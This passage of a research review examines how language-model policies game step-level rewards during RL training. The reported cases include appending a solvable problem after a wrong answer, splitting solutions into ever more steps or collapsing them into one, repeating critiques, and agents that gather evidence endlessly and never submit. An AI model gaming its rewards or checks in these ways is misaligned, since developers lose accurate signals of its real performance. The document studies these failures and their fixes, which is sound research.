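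Cheng and colleagues prevented this outcome by giving the policy a checker's reward on 800 of the 8,000 training problems, along with step rewards on all 8,000. Training was then about as stable as with a checker on every problem, and the average score rose from 49.3 to 53.3.

The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks, because most of it comes from one test, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average over the other four tests rose by only 0.6 points. The mixed runs also used twice the learning rate. But the two smaller or less specialized models also improved, by 3.0 and 2.0 points, and the sharp fall in correct results did not occur.

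Checkers can also reinforce bad text. In a mixed run with doubled step rewards, long, highly repetitive responses that still passed the checker first appeared at update 361. By update 365, reward and accuracy had collapsed. Treating such responses as wrong didn't help much, because the policy began repeating itself in near-synonyms that the repetition filter missed. Rewarding worthless text set off the collapse, but the collapse itself was instability, since reward fell along with accuracy.

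### One scorer and opposite exploits in ScalePRM

The most informative comparison of rules is in *ScalePRM*, by Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025). They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to explain and judge each step in writing, then give a final verdict on the response. They used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B during GRPO training on 17,000 problems.

At first the reward was a single verdict on the whole response, but this didn't prevent gaming. The policy learned to attempt the problem and then append a different one that it could solve. In one case it got a question about walking speed wrong, added a simple matrix multiplication, and received the full reward of 1. Training rewards reached 1 within 50 to 100 updates, and test accuracy fell to nearly zero. A reward model that gave a verdict without judging steps failed in the same way, though only after 400 updates.

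Rahman and colleagues then gave zero reward to any response with more than one final answer or with text after the final answer. With this restriction, training on the verdict-only reward produced an average score of 47.4 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9 percent for training with a checker that knew the correct answers.

Adding step scores caused new problems. One rule mixed the verdict with the share of steps judged correct:

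R = 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × k/n,

where k of the n steps are correct. The policy split its work into ever smaller steps. It solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 at update 270, with the same correct result. This rule had the lowest accuracy of the four they compared.

Splitting a response into more steps can raise the reward only slightly. With one step marked wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 adds 0.4 × (38/39 − 18/19), or about 0.01. But when all responses to a prompt get the same verdict, GRPO's normalization magnifies differences this small, as it does with KL penalties in the reward.

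Another rule, Global Step-Reward, gave each step +1/n if it was correct and −1/n if it was wrong, and the policy collapsed to one step. It looks like the opposite incentive, yet the total is

(k − (n − k))/n = 2k/n − 1,

which ranks responses exactly as k/n does. The two rules differ in how they turn scores into advantages. Global Step-Reward subtracts the average step score, taken over all steps in the group, from every step. If that average is 0.1, a correct response of ten steps has an advantage of zero everywhere before scaling, while a correct response of one step has 0.9. This is the same flaw as in PURE's step-level baseline.

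Rahman and colleagues instead point to dilution, since a single step earns 1 and each of ten steps earns only 0.1. But the ten scores also add up to 1, so dilution can't explain the pressure on the opening tokens. The policy also did some true gaming by putting everything into one marked step. The process reward model then split the text itself and usually judged the first part correct, so a flawed response could still earn the full step reward.

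Both rules used the same scorer, starting policy, problems and main GRPO settings. The weight on the step scores differed, and one rule gave every token in a response the same advantage while the other varied it by step. The scorer alone therefore doesn't determine the direction of the exploit, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part of the rule. Changing only the baseline in Global Step-Reward would test the explanation above.

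A fourth rule, Selective Advantage, kept the verdict's advantage only on steps whose judgment agreed with the verdict, so in a failed response it penalized only the steps judged wrong. Without a penalty for extra steps, responses grew even more than under the mixed reward, and the scorer found few errors in the long ones. Selective Advantage also had the highest accuracy, 44.0 percent on three tests compared with 41.1 percent for the verdict alone, though this figure may come from a different run than the one without the step penalty.

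### Repeated critiques

Later cases show the same pattern outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. Correct picks often came with poor critiques, so the researchers added a process reward for similarity to human-written critiques.

The first measure was recall, the share of the person's points that the model also made. Adding points to a critique can't lower recall, and the policy soon wrote far too many. Training reward increased while benchmark results got worse.

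Wang and colleagues switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the model's points that match the person's. If a person made four points, a five-point critique that includes three of them has an F1 of 0.67, while a twenty-point critique that includes all four has an F1 of only 0.33. This worked at first, but late in long runs the policy began repeating identical critiques, and the process reward rose while the share of correct picks declined. They then instructed the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first.

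The process reward here was one number for the entire critique. It had the same granularity as the reward for the pick, and the policy gamed it anyway. Wang and colleagues describe the gaming without giving figures, so its extent is unknown.

### Video editors that never finished

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, give the best-documented recent case. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit movie trailers, which takes dozens of turns of viewing footage and running tools. The outcome reward scored the finished edit. A process reward from a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated every turn −1, 0 or +1, averaged over three votes. The advantage of a turn was

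A = A_outcome + λ A_process,

where A_process compares the turn's rating with those of the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task.

With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward continued to rise, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. The policy kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or context. In another run, the researchers kept λ at 0.5 for 20 updates, reduced it to zero by update 30, and trained on the outcome reward alone for the last 20 updates.

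| | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | Fading λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on selecting shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Score on sound and transitions | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Attempts cut off (percent) | 1.5 | 0.3 | 44.1 | 6.2 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |

This rule doesn't reward the number of turns directly. The rating instructions may be another reason the policy stopped finishing. A turn that uncovers new information earns +1, while routine file operations and status reports earn 0. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts inspect something new and earn +1, while one delivers its edit and earns 0. The delivering turn's process advantage is −2.5, which contributes −1.2 at λ = 0.5, and only a clearly better outcome could offset that.

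The process reward did help on the longest task, sound and transitions. The untrained policy took 87 turns on average for this task, and a single outcome score can't separate the good turns from the bad ones. Fading λ kept this benefit, and on the other three tasks it scored about the same as the outcome reward alone, averaging 0.568 against 0.559.

The researchers chose the fading period for λ after seeing when the run with a fixed λ went wrong, which a developer can't do the first time. Each result also comes from only one training seed. The four evaluations per task reduce noise in the scores but don't measure how results would vary between training runs. The drop under a fixed λ is probably too large to be due to chance, but the lead of fading λ over outcome-only training is less certain.

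*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account, describes a similar failure in agents that use websites. An agent rewarded for each step kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form. Giving step rewards only after success was an overcorrection, because a policy that always fails at first then gets no feedback. The account recommends rewarding verified progress throughout and giving rewards for things like efficiency only after success.

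### Is the scorer to blame?

A skeptic could attribute all of these failures to bad scorers and argue that better ones would make the aggregation rule irrelevant. Several cases fit this explanation. The process reward model in PURE overrated "Thank you.", and ScalePRM's overrated responses with appended problems. When Wang and colleagues froze a model that predicted their process reward, it became less accurate as the policy's writing changed during training, while a version they kept updating stayed accurate. Process reward models are a known weak point, and *Reward Under Attack* (2026) studies their robustness to exploitation.

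But scorer error can't explain every case. In the rotation example, the scores were reasonable and the sum still favored planning. Gao and colleagues' scorer gave single words low scores, but the policy still gained reward from them. A scorer trained to judge correctness makes no error when it gives credit to "correct but useless" steps. In ScalePRM, the same scorer led to many small steps under one rule and a single step under another.

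*Chart-RVR* (2025) describes a length reward that did not use a learned model. The developers rewarded a model for reasoning past a length threshold when reading charts, and the model wrote several identical steps. They then gave part of the length reward at a lower threshold and nothing for runs of blank lines.

Most plausibly, the scorer's blind spots determine which easily written text scores well, and the rule determines whether the policy gains by writing more of it, merging it into one step, or leaving out the hard part. The minimum and the fixed baseline each removed an exploit without repairing the scorer. The checker, used on a tenth of the problems, helped where changing the rule could not.

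Finer-grained rewards add to the risk of gaming mainly because the policy controls the number of steps. Models can also game coarser rewards, as the appended problems and repeated critiques show. A direct test would pair each of several scorers of known accuracy, including perfect labels on synthetic arithmetic, with each of several aggregation rules. If the policy still padded its solutions when perfect labels were summed, scorer errors could not be the cause.

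### What failure reports leave out

These reports show that policies can game step rewards, but not how often they do. Cheng, Gao, Rahman and their colleagues each describe failures that their own methods fix, so they had reason to look for failures and to show the most striking ones. Teams whose step rewards worked have less to write about, and teams that gave up on process rewards may not publish or may mention it only in a sentence.

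Surveys can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists reasoning without solving, too few steps and meaningless repetition as common forms of reward hacking, citing Cheng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues for the list. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise reports unnecessary steps and extremely short responses. Most of the mathematics cases involve Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and these models may share weaknesses that others lack. Estimating a failure rate would require a record of every run that a group started with step rewards, including each run's rule, scorer and an independent measure of quality.
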